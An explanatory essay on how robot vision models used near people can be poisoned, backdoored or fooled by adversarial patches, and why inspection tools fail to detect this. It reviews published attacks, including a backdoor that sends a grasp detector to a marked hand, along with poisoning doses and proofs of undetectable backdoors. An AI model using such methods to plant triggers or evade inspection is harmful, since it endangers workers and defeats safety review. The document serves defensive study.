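# Detecting manipulated or unpredictable behaviour in the learned vision of robots that work near people

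## What a robot's learned vision does and how it goes wrong

A learned vision model is a neural network that learns to interpret camera images from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Robots use such models to find objects, pick up parts and take tools from people's hands, because a workshop contains too many shapes, surfaces and kinds of light for anyone to write rules for them all. Nobody has written down what the model should do with each possible image, so there is no record to consult, and for some images the robot will do things that its builders never intended. Many of these responses are accidents of training, but some could be deliberate. A person who supplies some of the training examples can plant a response that stays hidden until a particular object comes into view.

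The older way to protect people from a robot arm was to keep them on the other side of a barrier. That doesn't work for a robot that takes an object from somebody's hand, because the robot and the person have to share a workspace. Whoever decides whether such a robot may work beside people therefore needs to know how it turns an image into a movement, and where that process can go wrong.

### From image to grip in separate modules

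*Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (Rosenberger, Cosgun and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that takes everyday objects from a person. A camera near the gripper records colour and distance at every pixel, and four learned models process its images. An object detector draws boxes around whatever the person might be holding. A body model marks the pixels that belong to a person. A hand model does the same for hands and fingers, which the body model tends to miss when an object partly covers them. A grasp detector selects where the gripper should close.

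That grasp detector goes back to Morrison, Corke and Leitner (2018), in *Closing the Loop for Robotic Grasping*. For a distance image $I$ their network computes three maps of the same size, $M_\theta(I) = (Q, \Phi, W)$. At each pixel $s$, $Q(s)$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 for a grasp centred there, $\Phi(s)$ is the angle of the gripper and $W(s)$ is how wide it should open. The robot takes the pixel with the highest score,

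$$s^* = \arg\max_s Q(s),$$

and converts it, with the measured distance and the camera's calibration, into a point in space. Before taking the maximum, Rosenberger and colleagues delete every pixel that the body or hand model has marked, plus a margin of five pixels. They average the chosen point over five frames, and the arm slows down over the last 7 cm.

The gripper goes to whatever in view scores highest. If a thumb scores higher than the part, the two models that mark people are the only learned components that can still rule the thumb out.

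In 520 handovers of 13 objects, the arm took the object safely 81.9% of the time. It failed to grasp the object in 10.8% of trials, and an observer stopped it in 5.8% because it looked unsafe, most often after the person had moved the object. The system kept its chosen grasp point once the arm had started to move. The four people handing over the objects had developed the system, which probably made the results better than they would be with other people. Rosenberger and colleagues concluded that the system needed more work before anyone could use it without supervision.

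### Training, weights and test accuracy

The $\theta$ in the formula stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Morrison and colleagues' network has 62,420 of them, while other grasping networks of the time had millions. Their training data began with 885 images of objects on which people had marked 5,110 good grasps. The target map holds a 1 in the central part of each marked grasp and a 0 everywhere else. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's maps and the target maps. The network learns whatever patterns in the images reduce this difference, without ever being taught what a hand or a knife is.

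Developers hold back some images from training to test whether the learned patterns carry over to new ones. Morrison and colleagues trained on 80% of their examples and scored the network on the remaining 20%. A model's score on held-back images is its test accuracy, which can be less reassuring than it sounds. Rosenberger and colleagues' hand model classified 98.6% of held-back pixels correctly. If that rate carried over to the robot's camera, about 4,300 pixels in each 640 by 480 image would still be wrong. The average does not show whether those pixels are scattered over the background or grouped on a fingertip.

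The hand model's training and held-back images came from videos that people shot with head-mounted cameras while sitting across from each other, whereas the robot's camera is mounted on its gripper. The grasp detector had learned from single objects lying on a table, so Rosenberger and colleagues inserted an artificial flat surface into the distance image, right behind the object, to make a handover resemble the training data.

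### From image straight to motion

The alternative design has no boxes, masks or quality map for an engineer to inspect. It uses a policy, which is a learned function that turns observations into robot actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motions directly. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took a VLA with general training in handling objects and trained it further on 100 recorded demonstrations in which one person steered the robot arm while another did assembly work beside it. At each step, the policy receives two camera images and the position of the arm and gripper. It outputs the next 16 positions, the arm carries out 8 of them, and the cycle repeats with new images.

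On a chair-assembly task, the robot handed over bolts and screwdrivers and took the screwdrivers back, completing every step in all 20 rollouts (complete attempts at the task). But Xu and colleagues found that their robots sometimes handed over an object before the person had reached for it, and they traced the fault to the training data. Each image in the demonstrations is paired with the next 16 positions of the robot's motion, which cover 1.6 seconds at ten positions a second. If the robot in a demonstration starts its handover at second 20, the image from second 19 shows a person still at work, but the motion recorded with it runs to second 20.6 and includes the start of the handover. The network therefore learns that it can start a handover while the person is still working. Carrying out fewer positions before taking a new image makes the fault rarer but does not remove it.

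Nobody tampered with anything in this case, and the scene was familiar. A robot can learn a bad habit from data that nobody has manipulated and still have a success rate of 100%.

### Three causes that a bystander cannot tell apart

Beyond such ordinary flaws, three causes of bad behaviour need separate treatment.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the scenes a model was trained on and those it meets in use. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current robot policies in simulation. On familiar tasks, all six succeeded in 96.5% to 98.1% of attempts, but these similar scores did not predict how the policies would handle changes. When the camera's viewpoint changed, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the best familiar score, dropped from 98.1% to 40.2% (Wang and colleagues list its results as pending verification), while π0.5, which had the lowest, dropped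 from 96.5% to 70.6%. Changed lighting lowered Xiaomi-Robotics-0's score by less than four points. A third policy, GR00T-N1.7, did better than Xiaomi-Robotics-0 under a new viewpoint but fell to 38.4% when the robot's own appearance or build changed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found the same weakness in smaller tests on real arms. With the camera in a position absent from training, one policy managed a task with headphones and a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. A policy that the researchers had trained to withstand camera changes managed 14 of 30, though it succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid.

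**An attacker can alter what the camera records while the robot is in use**, without changing the training data or the model's weights. For instance, the attacker can place a printed patch in view, with a pattern that pushes the model towards error. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can query the model and use some of its internal information, but who sees only the start of a task and must then leave one fixed patch in view. In simulation, between 72% and 90% of task attempts failed, depending on the group of tasks. The patches also disrupted physical robots.

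A **backdoor** is a planted response that appears only when a trigger is present and otherwise leaves normal behaviour intact. The attacker chooses the trigger, which can be an object, mark, word or pose. Backdoors are usually planted through data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants, or simply works worse. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) points out that a single malicious contributor can put poisoned examples into a shared robot dataset. In *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, Li, Gao and Chong (2025) gave a grasp detector a backdoor that directs the gripper to a marked hand.

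For example, a worker might hold out a metal bracket to a robot arm, which approaches as it has all morning, then veers a few centimetres and closes on her glove. The gloves may be new, with a pattern that no training image contained, so that the hand model missed her fingers. Someone may have left a printed sheet on the bench with a pattern designed to fool this model. Or the sticker on her cuff may match a mark that a data supplier planted in the training data a year ago. The arm's movement looks the same in all three cases. Removing the gloves, the sheet or the sticker doesn't distinguish between them either, because the fault disappears each time.

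The versions arose differently, so they need different remedies. More training images of gloves should help with the unfamiliar gloves, but there is no reason to expect them to remove a planted response to a sticker. The versions also differ in when the fault will recur. New gloves and odd lighting turn up at some rate, which prolonged testing can estimate. A trigger can turn up whenever somebody chooses to bring it, so a low failure rate in ordinary work is very little evidence of how the robot will behave when the trigger is present.

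### Counting failures and alarms

Suppose engineers record 100 rollouts, of which 20 go wrong. A runtime monitor, a separate check on the model while the robot works, raises an alarm in 15 of the 20 bad rollouts and in 4 of the 80 good ones. Its detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, and its false alarm rate is 4/80, or 5%.

The share of alarms that are real is separate from both numbers, and it depends on how common bad rollouts are. In this sample it is 15 out of 19. If only 4 of 400 rollouts go wrong, the same monitor catches 3 and raises about 20 false alarms, 5% of the other 396. Roughly one alarm in eight is then real, and the people beside the robot may well start to ignore them all.

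Attack success rate is the share of attempts with the trigger present in which the attacker's outcome occurs. If the trigger is in view in 50 attempts and the attacker gets the intended result in 30, the rate is 60%. Researchers also use the term for attacks with printed patches, and they differ in what they count as the outcome. Wang, Han and colleagues counted every failed attempt, so a robot that fails a quarter of its tasks without an attack would still score 25%. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports a stricter case. On a real arm, backdoored policies carried out a specific sequence that the attacker had chosen, such as putting fried chicken into a rubbish can, with an attack success rate of 50%. That is more alarming than 50% of tasks failing. However, the same policies succeeded on only 60% of normal tasks, and a robot that fails that often is unlikely to go into service without someone investigating.

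### What has happened outside the laboratory

On 7 November 2023 an industrial robot grabbed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed him against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check this one. The Yonhap news agency reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was stacking (The Korea Times, *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, 2023).

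The police gave a different account the next day. According to the Associated Press report in The Star, *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), the head of investigations at the local station said the robot was not an advanced, AI-powered machine and simply moved boxes onto pallets. An anonymous official said its sensors identify boxes and that the man had walked up to it carrying a box, which probably set it off. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he said. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) also includes this denial. Police were still investigating possible defects.

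If the unnamed official is right, the sensor detected a real box, but the system could not take account of the man holding it. The death was not caused by a poisoned vision model, and nothing published about it suggests that the robot used a learned model. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 accident in South Korea as a reason to worry about robot vision, but they note that the robots in such accidents typically used traditional methods.

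The research literature on poisoning contains demonstrations staged by researchers, some of them on real robot arms, but no documented case of a poisoned robot in actual use has come to light there. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers, and its overview of backdoor attacks lists potential dangers, not incidents. This is limited reassurance, because the frequency of poisoning in the field is unknown. News archives or incident databases could hold cases that research papers lack, and a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary malfunction to any investigator who did not examine the training data.

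### An invented handover cell

In a hypothetical workplace, a robot arm takes finished parts from a worker's hand 400 times a shift. A camera films the space between them, and a grasp detector of the kind described above scores every pixel and sends the gripper to the highest score. The firm collected some of the training images itself and got the rest from third parties, such as a labelling contractor, a public dataset or volunteers. The detector does well on images held back from training, and the arm has worked without trouble in trials. Someone now has to decide whether to allow it into daily use.

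At one shift a day and 250 working days a year, the cell performs 100,000 handovers a year. An accidental fault that occurs once in 10,000 handovers would appear about ten times a year. A trial lasting one full shift, or 400 handovers, would miss it about 96% of the time, since $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{400} \approx 0.96$. Protective stops and limits on force may keep such a fault from injuring anyone. If nobody brings a backdoor's trigger to the trial, no number of handovers will reveal the backdoor.

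## Why inspecting a vision model does not show whether it is safe

A trial can miss a backdoor, so whoever approves the handover cell may want to examine the model itself. Anyone with the model's file can read all of its weights. Inspecting the controller works quite well for older robots, because an engineer can compare it with the equations of motion it is supposed to implement. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), for which engineers have had no principled way to explain a failure beyond watching the robot.

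### Nothing to compare the weights with

An inspector needs a description of correct behaviour to find a fault, and none exists for recognising a hand. Developers instead use labelled images and require the network to get most of them right.

That demand leaves a lot open, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the gap to define a backdoor. Let $D$ be the images that a model meets in ordinary use, with their correct labels. The error rate of a model $f$ is

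$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x) \neq y].$$

Many functions keep the error rate below an acceptable limit $\varepsilon_0$. An attacker selects one that also gives wrong outputs on images the attacker chooses. Like a model that has not been tampered with, it passes the accuracy test because its error rate is below $\varepsilon_0$.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored vision-language-action models in simulation, using two published attacks and four groups of tasks. The models succeeded in 92.6% to 98.6% of attempts without the trigger, but in none when the trigger was in view.

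These models also have too many weights for an inspector to read. The VLAs that Grant and colleagues studied have between 450 million and 7 billion weights, and no block of them is set aside for recognising hands. Units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, so an inspector who understood one of a unit's responses could still miss another.

Buyers also tend to receive a model, and later its updates, without the data used to train them. Each update replaces weights that somebody may already have inspected. Further training on the buyer's own clean data does not reliably remove an attack, since one of the two that Fu and colleagues tested survives it. A firm also does not avoid the problem by training its own grasp detector on top of a downloaded vision encoder, a general-purpose network that turns images into numbers for other models. Li and colleagues warn that weaknesses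 in these shared encoders pass to every system built on them.

### Saliency maps

Researchers have developed tools to make a network's workings visible. A saliency map marks the parts of an image on which the output depended. In its simplest form it is a derivative. For the grasp detector, with distance image $I$ and chosen grasp point $s^*$, the value of the map at pixel $p$ is

$$S(p) = \left|\frac{\partial Q(s^*)}{\partial I(p)}\right|.$$

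A saliency map shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the robot's grasp score. Software draws these values over the image as a heat map, which is brightest where the score would change most. An inspector is reassured if the bright area covers the metal bracket the robot is meant to grasp, but has something to investigate if it covers a sticker on the worker's cuff.

But a map of one image does not show what the model will respond to in the next, and it cannot mark the sticker if the sticker is absent. A map can also look sensible for reasons that have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change greatly as the weights are replaced. Plain derivative maps did change, but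 some popular refinements, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same picture as before. That picture resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines, which people find convincing because objects have outlines.

Attention weights, which measure how strongly a VLA's internal units use each part of the image, are easy to misread in the same way. Fu and colleagues use them only to flag suspicious regions, because objects needed for the task also get high weights in a clean model. They then cover each region and check whether the model's internal state returns to normal. This test gives better evidence, but it requires an image that contains the trigger.

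### Feature visualisations

A feature visualisation needs no photographs at all. The inspector picks a unit $k$ in the network, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\right].$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the unit's response to image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps the generated image from becoming noise. That image is supposed to show what the unit has learned to detect. In principle, it could reveal that the unit responds to a sticker that appears in no test image, which makes the method much more attractive than saliency for finding backdoors.

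A supplier can rig the visualisations used to inspect a vision model. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed images of the researchers' choosing, unrelated to how the same units handled natural photographs. This works because a visualisation is an unusual image, and a network can route unusual images through different internal paths. The researchers also found that unrigged networks processed visualisations quite differently from photographs, so a visualisation may mislead even when the supplier is honest.

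### A test with planted faults

It is hard to tell whether such tools work when nobody knows what faults a model has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted the faults themselves. They put 12 backdoors into an image classifier with 1,000 categories. Each backdoor had a trigger that an ordinary person would recognise. Four triggers were small pictures inserted into the image, such as a smiley, and four were textures applied to the whole image. The last four were everyday objects already in the photographs. For these, they changed only the label, so a photograph containing a fork, for example, was labelled "cicada".

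| Trigger | Training images altered | Success rate on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted picture | 1 in 3,000 for each trigger | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Texture | 1 in 3,000 for each trigger | 82.0% to 100% |
| Everyday object | about 1 in 1,500 for each trigger | 30.8% to 42.8% |

All this lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. A buyer with no unmanipulated copy for comparison would have little reason to find the classifier's accuracy suspicious.

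Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods under generous conditions, giving each method an image that already contained the inserted picture. They measured how closely each method's map matched the picture's location. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector. Casper and colleagues report that saliency tools had often struggled against trivial baselines in earlier tests too.

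Casper and colleagues then tested seven methods that create images from scratch, four of which were feature visualisations, and measured how much the images helped people identify the triggers. These methods did better than saliency methods, though the researchers still saw much room for improvement. The method that did best on average used an image generator to produce patches with recognisable features. A method for reconstructing triggers had worked for its inventors on triggers of a few pixels, but it worked less well on larger and more complex ones.

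Even this test was probably easier than the inspector's job. The tools searched for whatever produced a known wrong answer, such as "cicada". Someone inspecting a purchased model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what the attacker wants it to do. With a classifier, the inspector could at least try every category in turn, but a policy that outputs a sequence of arm positions has no list of categories to try.

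### What researchers can locate inside a VLA

Interpretability researchers have since turned to robot policies. Grant and colleagues studied five VLAs and one policy without language in more than 420,000 rollouts. In their main experiment, they recorded a network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, while the robot carried out task A. They then started task B in a different scene and overwrote the activations at chosen layers with the recorded ones. If those layers encode the task, such as "pick up the cup", the robot should look for the cup in the new scene. If they encode a path through space, it should repeat the old movement.

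With transplanted activations, π0.5 made the robot repeat the old movement in 99.6% of 1,968 rollouts. On a real arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the recorded position and either picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. However, the transplanted activations prevailed in only 52.1% of cases with SmolVLA and 57.0% with GR00T N1.5, so findings about one model may not hold for another.

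Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning a person can name. The team identified 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space. In some policies, they could also separate the parts that select a goal from the parts that produce the movement. Other groups have used internal features to change a robot's speed, how high it lifts or which object it chooses.

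One of their results shows that a good description of a model's activations can easily leave out something vital. They averaged π0.5's activations over the steps of a planned movement, and an autoencoder reproduced those averages, preserving more than 95% of their variation. When they put the reproduction back into the policy, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averages no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it. Keeping the steps separate is safer for π0.5, but SmolVLA works whether or not they are averaged.

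The method also depends on recorded behaviour. Grant and colleagues find the feature for a concept by comparing activations from tasks that involve the concept with activations from tasks that don't. There are no recordings to compare for a sticker that nobody has thought of.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures so far may be due to the tools, and better tools may find backdoors that current ones miss. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no efficient tool could find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

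In the paper's setting, a customer has an outside firm do all the training. The firm returns a classifier with two possible outputs and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the firm can take any input $x$ and compute a slightly different input $x'$ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. This backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. The paper's two main constructions differ in what the tester may see.

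Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can miss a backdoor in any model. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When the signature is valid, the component controls the output. Without the key, the tester cannot find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added component, so someone who examines the network's structure might notice it.

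**A tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data** can still be defeated, but for a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Training fits only the outer weights $w_i$, while the inner weights $g_i$ are random numbers drawn at the start. The attacker follows the training procedure but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction hidden in it. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the sign of the whole sum. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices, whose difficulty newer forms of encryption also rely on. A similar construction works for another kind of network with one hidden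 layer, but it assumes that a different problem is hard. One weakness of this type of backdoor is that anyone who obtains the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves.

Developers of most vision models train the inner layers too, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether its hidden-direction backdoors would survive such training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to networks with many layers, but the first layer must still be fixed and random, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Within those limits their result is stronger, because even a tester with unlimited computing time could do almost no better than guess whether a network has a backdoor. The key here instead lets its holder turn any input into a very different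 one that the network treats as nearly identical. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention other constructions from 2026 that target more practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees.

### Attackers who supply only data

In these proofs the attacker runs the training or modifies the model. A labelling contractor who slips bad examples into a dataset has far less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that when an attacker plants a trigger rule purely through the labels of training examples, the network has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

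Kaneko checked this on four language models. One secret rule depended on a single position in a list of 16 numbers. The backdoored models learned to apply it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Another rule mixed all 16 positions using secret weights, and both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

This helps someone who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps after an accident. It does little for the buyer of a model that seems to work normally, because Kaneko's proof is about working out the rule from labelled examples and explicitly does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists.

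### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a treatment removes any backdoor and does not harm a clean model, people can apply it without knowing whether their model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues make this argument in a 2024 paper, in reply to the 2022 theorem by a group that includes two of the same researchers. They compare it to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

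The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find $x + y$, a user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out $u$. Each of the three computations has an 85% chance of being correct, so the round succeeds about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many rounds is almost always right. This works even if the program gets $x + y$ wrong, because the user never requests that sum directly.

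For a model, the defender likewise queries random inputs and uses the results to work out the answer for the suspect input. This works only if the correct answers follow a known pattern. In one version, the correct answers must lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks pairs of random points that lie on a line with the suspect input. For each pair, the defender fits a straight line to the model's two answers to estimate the answer for the suspect input, then takes the median estimate over many pairs. Other versions allow polynomials or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

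Images fit these conditions poorly. To guarantee a final answer within $\delta$ of the right one, the basic linear version requires the supplied model to be within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input values. A distance image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 values, so the model would have to be about six million times more precise than the answer the defender needs. A refined version reduces this penalty if the noise in the true labels is harmless, but there is no reason to think that "this pixel belongs to a hand" is close to a linear function of the image. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in the future.

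We can conclude little about the arm in the handover cell from either paper. The 2022 theorem establishes that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that anyone has put one in a robot. Its triggers are exact numerical changes to an input, whereas a sticker's appearance to a camera varies with angle and light. Goldwasser and colleagues do note that error-correcting codes could help a signature survive some disturbance. There is no comparable proof that the backdoors researchers have planted in VLAs are undetectable, and Fu and colleagues found internal signs of two of them when the trigger was in view. Scanning a purchased model is therefore still worthwhile, because signs of a backdoor would be a strong reason to keep the robot away from people. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, and nobody knows how to quantify it.

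## How poisoned training data changes what a robot does

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by supplying training examples that pair some mark with a wrong answer, without editing the weights. Ordinary training fits the weights to these examples along with all the others. The model therefore learns the backdoor the same way it learns everything else, which is one reason inspectors find it hard to pick out.

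### Normal and poisoned examples in one average

Training shrinks the average error over all the examples, and nothing in the procedure separates honest examples from poisoned ones. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, write the usual goal of a backdoor attack as a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f_\theta(A(x)),\, y_t)\big].$$

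Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a normal image and $y$ is its correct answer. $A(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants. $L$ measures the error, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the poisoned examples count. An attacker who supplies only data controls $\lambda$ through the number of poisoned examples. If they make up a share $\rho$ of the training data, then $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$, so a share of 5% gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.053.

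The loss term for normal examples keeps the robot working because any change to the weights that spoils ordinary grasps increases this term, and training tends to reverse the change. The loss term for poisoned examples shrinks when the model gives the attacker's answer to images that contain the trigger.

A term with so little weight can still affect the model because the trigger distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones. A large network can learn to give the attacker's answer when the mark is present and the correct answer otherwise. Random wrong labels on 5% of ordinary images would have little effect, because similar images would have conflicting labels and the model would do best to follow the majority.

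Suppose that, late in training, the average error on normal examples has fallen to 0.02, while the error on every poisoned example is still 1. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the overall average error is $0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.069$. Perfecting the normal task would reduce this by 0.019 and learning the trigger would reduce it by 0.05, so most of the remaining improvement could come from learning the trigger.

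The separation is less clean in practice, because normal and poisoned examples adjust the same weights. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on demonstrations of which 1% were poisoned, and compared the weight changes that would reduce the error on each kind of example. With ordinary training, these changes conflicted in about 68% of comparisons. A robot trained on a small amount of poisoned data may therefore fail to learn the poisoned behaviour, or may learn it but perform its normal task less well.

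### Why a trigger is easy to learn

Neural networks tend to rely on whatever feature reduces the error most easily, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Li and colleagues, who built the grasp detector backdoor mentioned earlier, give the example of cows. If most photographs of cows in the training data show them on grass, a network may learn that a large green area means "cow", because colour is easier to learn than the animal's shape. The network then misclassifies a cow in the sea, even though nobody introduced the error deliberately.

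A trigger is a mark that somebody deliberately adds to training images to create a shortcut. To place a good grasp on an unfamiliar spanner, a detector has to work out edges, widths and distances that differ from object to object. The trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, and the recorded grasp is always at the trigger.

In an experiment with models that classify people's actions, the attacker's trigger was much less effective when the network could get the poisoned examples right without using it as a shortcut. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, usually relabelled the poisoned examples as the action that the attacker wanted the model to report. When they poisoned 1% of a dataset this way, the trigger worked in 64% to nearly 100% of tests. In one variant, they left all labels correct and added the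 trigger only to examples that really showed that action, so the network could classify them from the action itself. The trigger then worked in 34% to 80% of tests, with 90% of the chosen action's examples poisoned (roughly 1% to 2% of each dataset).

### A grasp detector that ranks a mark above every object

Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, where the attacker wants the model to mislabel an object such as a stop sign. A grasp detector outputs scores rather than categories, so Li and colleagues aimed to make a marked region score higher than everything else in view, whatever the objects were. The region could be the handle of a knife, the blade or a person's hand.

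They assumed an attacker who can alter training data but cannot access the customer's model. In the poisoned images, the only grasp recorded as good was on the mark. They tested five detectors on four public datasets. The detectors included the network by Morrison and colleagues described earlier and a later version of it. One of the datasets, Cornell, contains the same 885 images that Morrison and colleagues started from.

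A predicted grasp counted as correct if it overlapped a recorded grasp enough and its angle was within 30 degrees of the recorded one. To measure the attack, the researchers put a mark at a random place in every test image and counted how often the detector's grasp landed on it, by the same standard. The ranges below cover the versions of the five detectors that use both colour and distance.

| Dataset | Share of images poisoned | Normal accuracy without poisoning | Normal accuracy after poisoning | Grasp on the mark |
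|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell (single objects) | 25% | 85.4% to 98.2% | 84.3% to 95.5% | 91.0% to 96.6% |
| Jacquard (simulated single objects) | 5% | 85.4% to 95.7% | 85.1% to 91.1% | 77.9% to 91.0% |
| CBRGD (several objects) | 25% | 83.0% to 91.5% | 76.8% to 90.2% | 86.6% to 98.8% |
| OCID (cluttered scenes) | 5% | 29.4% to 61.6% | 23.2% to 58.8% | 89.8% to 99.4% |

The largest loss of normal accuracy for any detector in the table was 6.7 percentage points, from 97.7% to 91.0% on Cornell. Cornell's test set has about 89 images, so this is a difference of six images. Li and colleagues took some of the "before" figures from the papers that introduced the detectors, so small differences in training could account for part of the loss.

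The OCID results fit well with the idea that the detectors learned a shortcut. In these cluttered scenes, the poisoned detectors found an acceptable grasp on a real object in at most 59% of images, but put the grasp on the mark in at least 90%. Clutter makes it harder to find a grasp on a real object but has little effect on how easy the mark is to find.

Leaving out colour doesn't protect a detector either. The network by Morrison and colleagues uses only distance images, yet after poisoning it placed its grasp on the mark in 95.5% of Cornell test images. Its normal accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 75.3%. The attack succeeded least often against a later version of the same network, at 59.6%, but that version also had the lowest normal accuracy on the dataset. These tests inserted the marks into image files. The attack would be harder with a real camera, because a flat printed sticker hardly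 shows up in a distance image.

### How much poison it takes

Li and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned images for one of the detectors on OCID.

| Share of training images poisoned | Average attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5% |
| 0.04% (one image) | 46.8% |
| 0.2% | 63.5% |
| 1% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 84.9% |
| 25% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 96.4% |

Averaged over its best results, an attack using one image led the gripper to the mark almost half the time. Li and colleagues trained the model for 50 epochs, which are complete passes through the training data, and measured attack accuracy after each one. They then took the best value in every block of five epochs and averaged the ten results. If five successive epochs gave 10%, 0%, 60%, 0% and 5%, the block would count as 60%, although its mean is 15%. This method makes a weak attack that works only in some epochs look more successful than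 it is.

The average also includes half-trained models, though a customer would normally use a finished one, so it can understate the attack's success. With 5% poison, this detector put its grasp on the mark in 97.2% of images in the main test, compared with 84.9% in the dose table. The table is good evidence that more poison makes the attack stronger and steadier during training, but it doesn't reliably show that a single poisoned image would give an attacker control over a finished detector.

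Even when none of the training data was poisoned, the detector sometimes ranked the mark above the real objects, though it had never seen the mark in training. This happened mostly in the early epochs and declined sharply as normal accuracy stabilised. Li and colleagues conclude that the data already contain natural shortcuts resembling the one they planted. They had chosen a mark that was likely to attract the detector, so an arbitrary sticker would probably have less effect.

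Manipulation and ordinary unpredictability are therefore harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In this experiment, poisoning strengthened a tendency the detector already had and kept it from fading during training. A detector trained on clean data might also send the gripper to a sticker, especially if its developers stopped training too early. For the handover cell, it would be sensible to test the detector with conspicuous labels and sleeve badges even if the firm made every training image itself.

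### Tests on a real arm

The physical tests used an xArm 5, a small robot arm, with a fixed camera looking down at the objects. For the single-object tests, Li and colleagues used a detector trained on the Cornell dataset with 25% of the data poisoned. Without the trigger, a printed mark, the arm picked up the object in 92.5% of 200 attempts. When they brought the mark into view, the arm grasped the mark instead in 68.5% of 200 attempts. That rate varied widely with the object present, from 17 of 20 attempts with glue to 5 of 20 with a strawberry.

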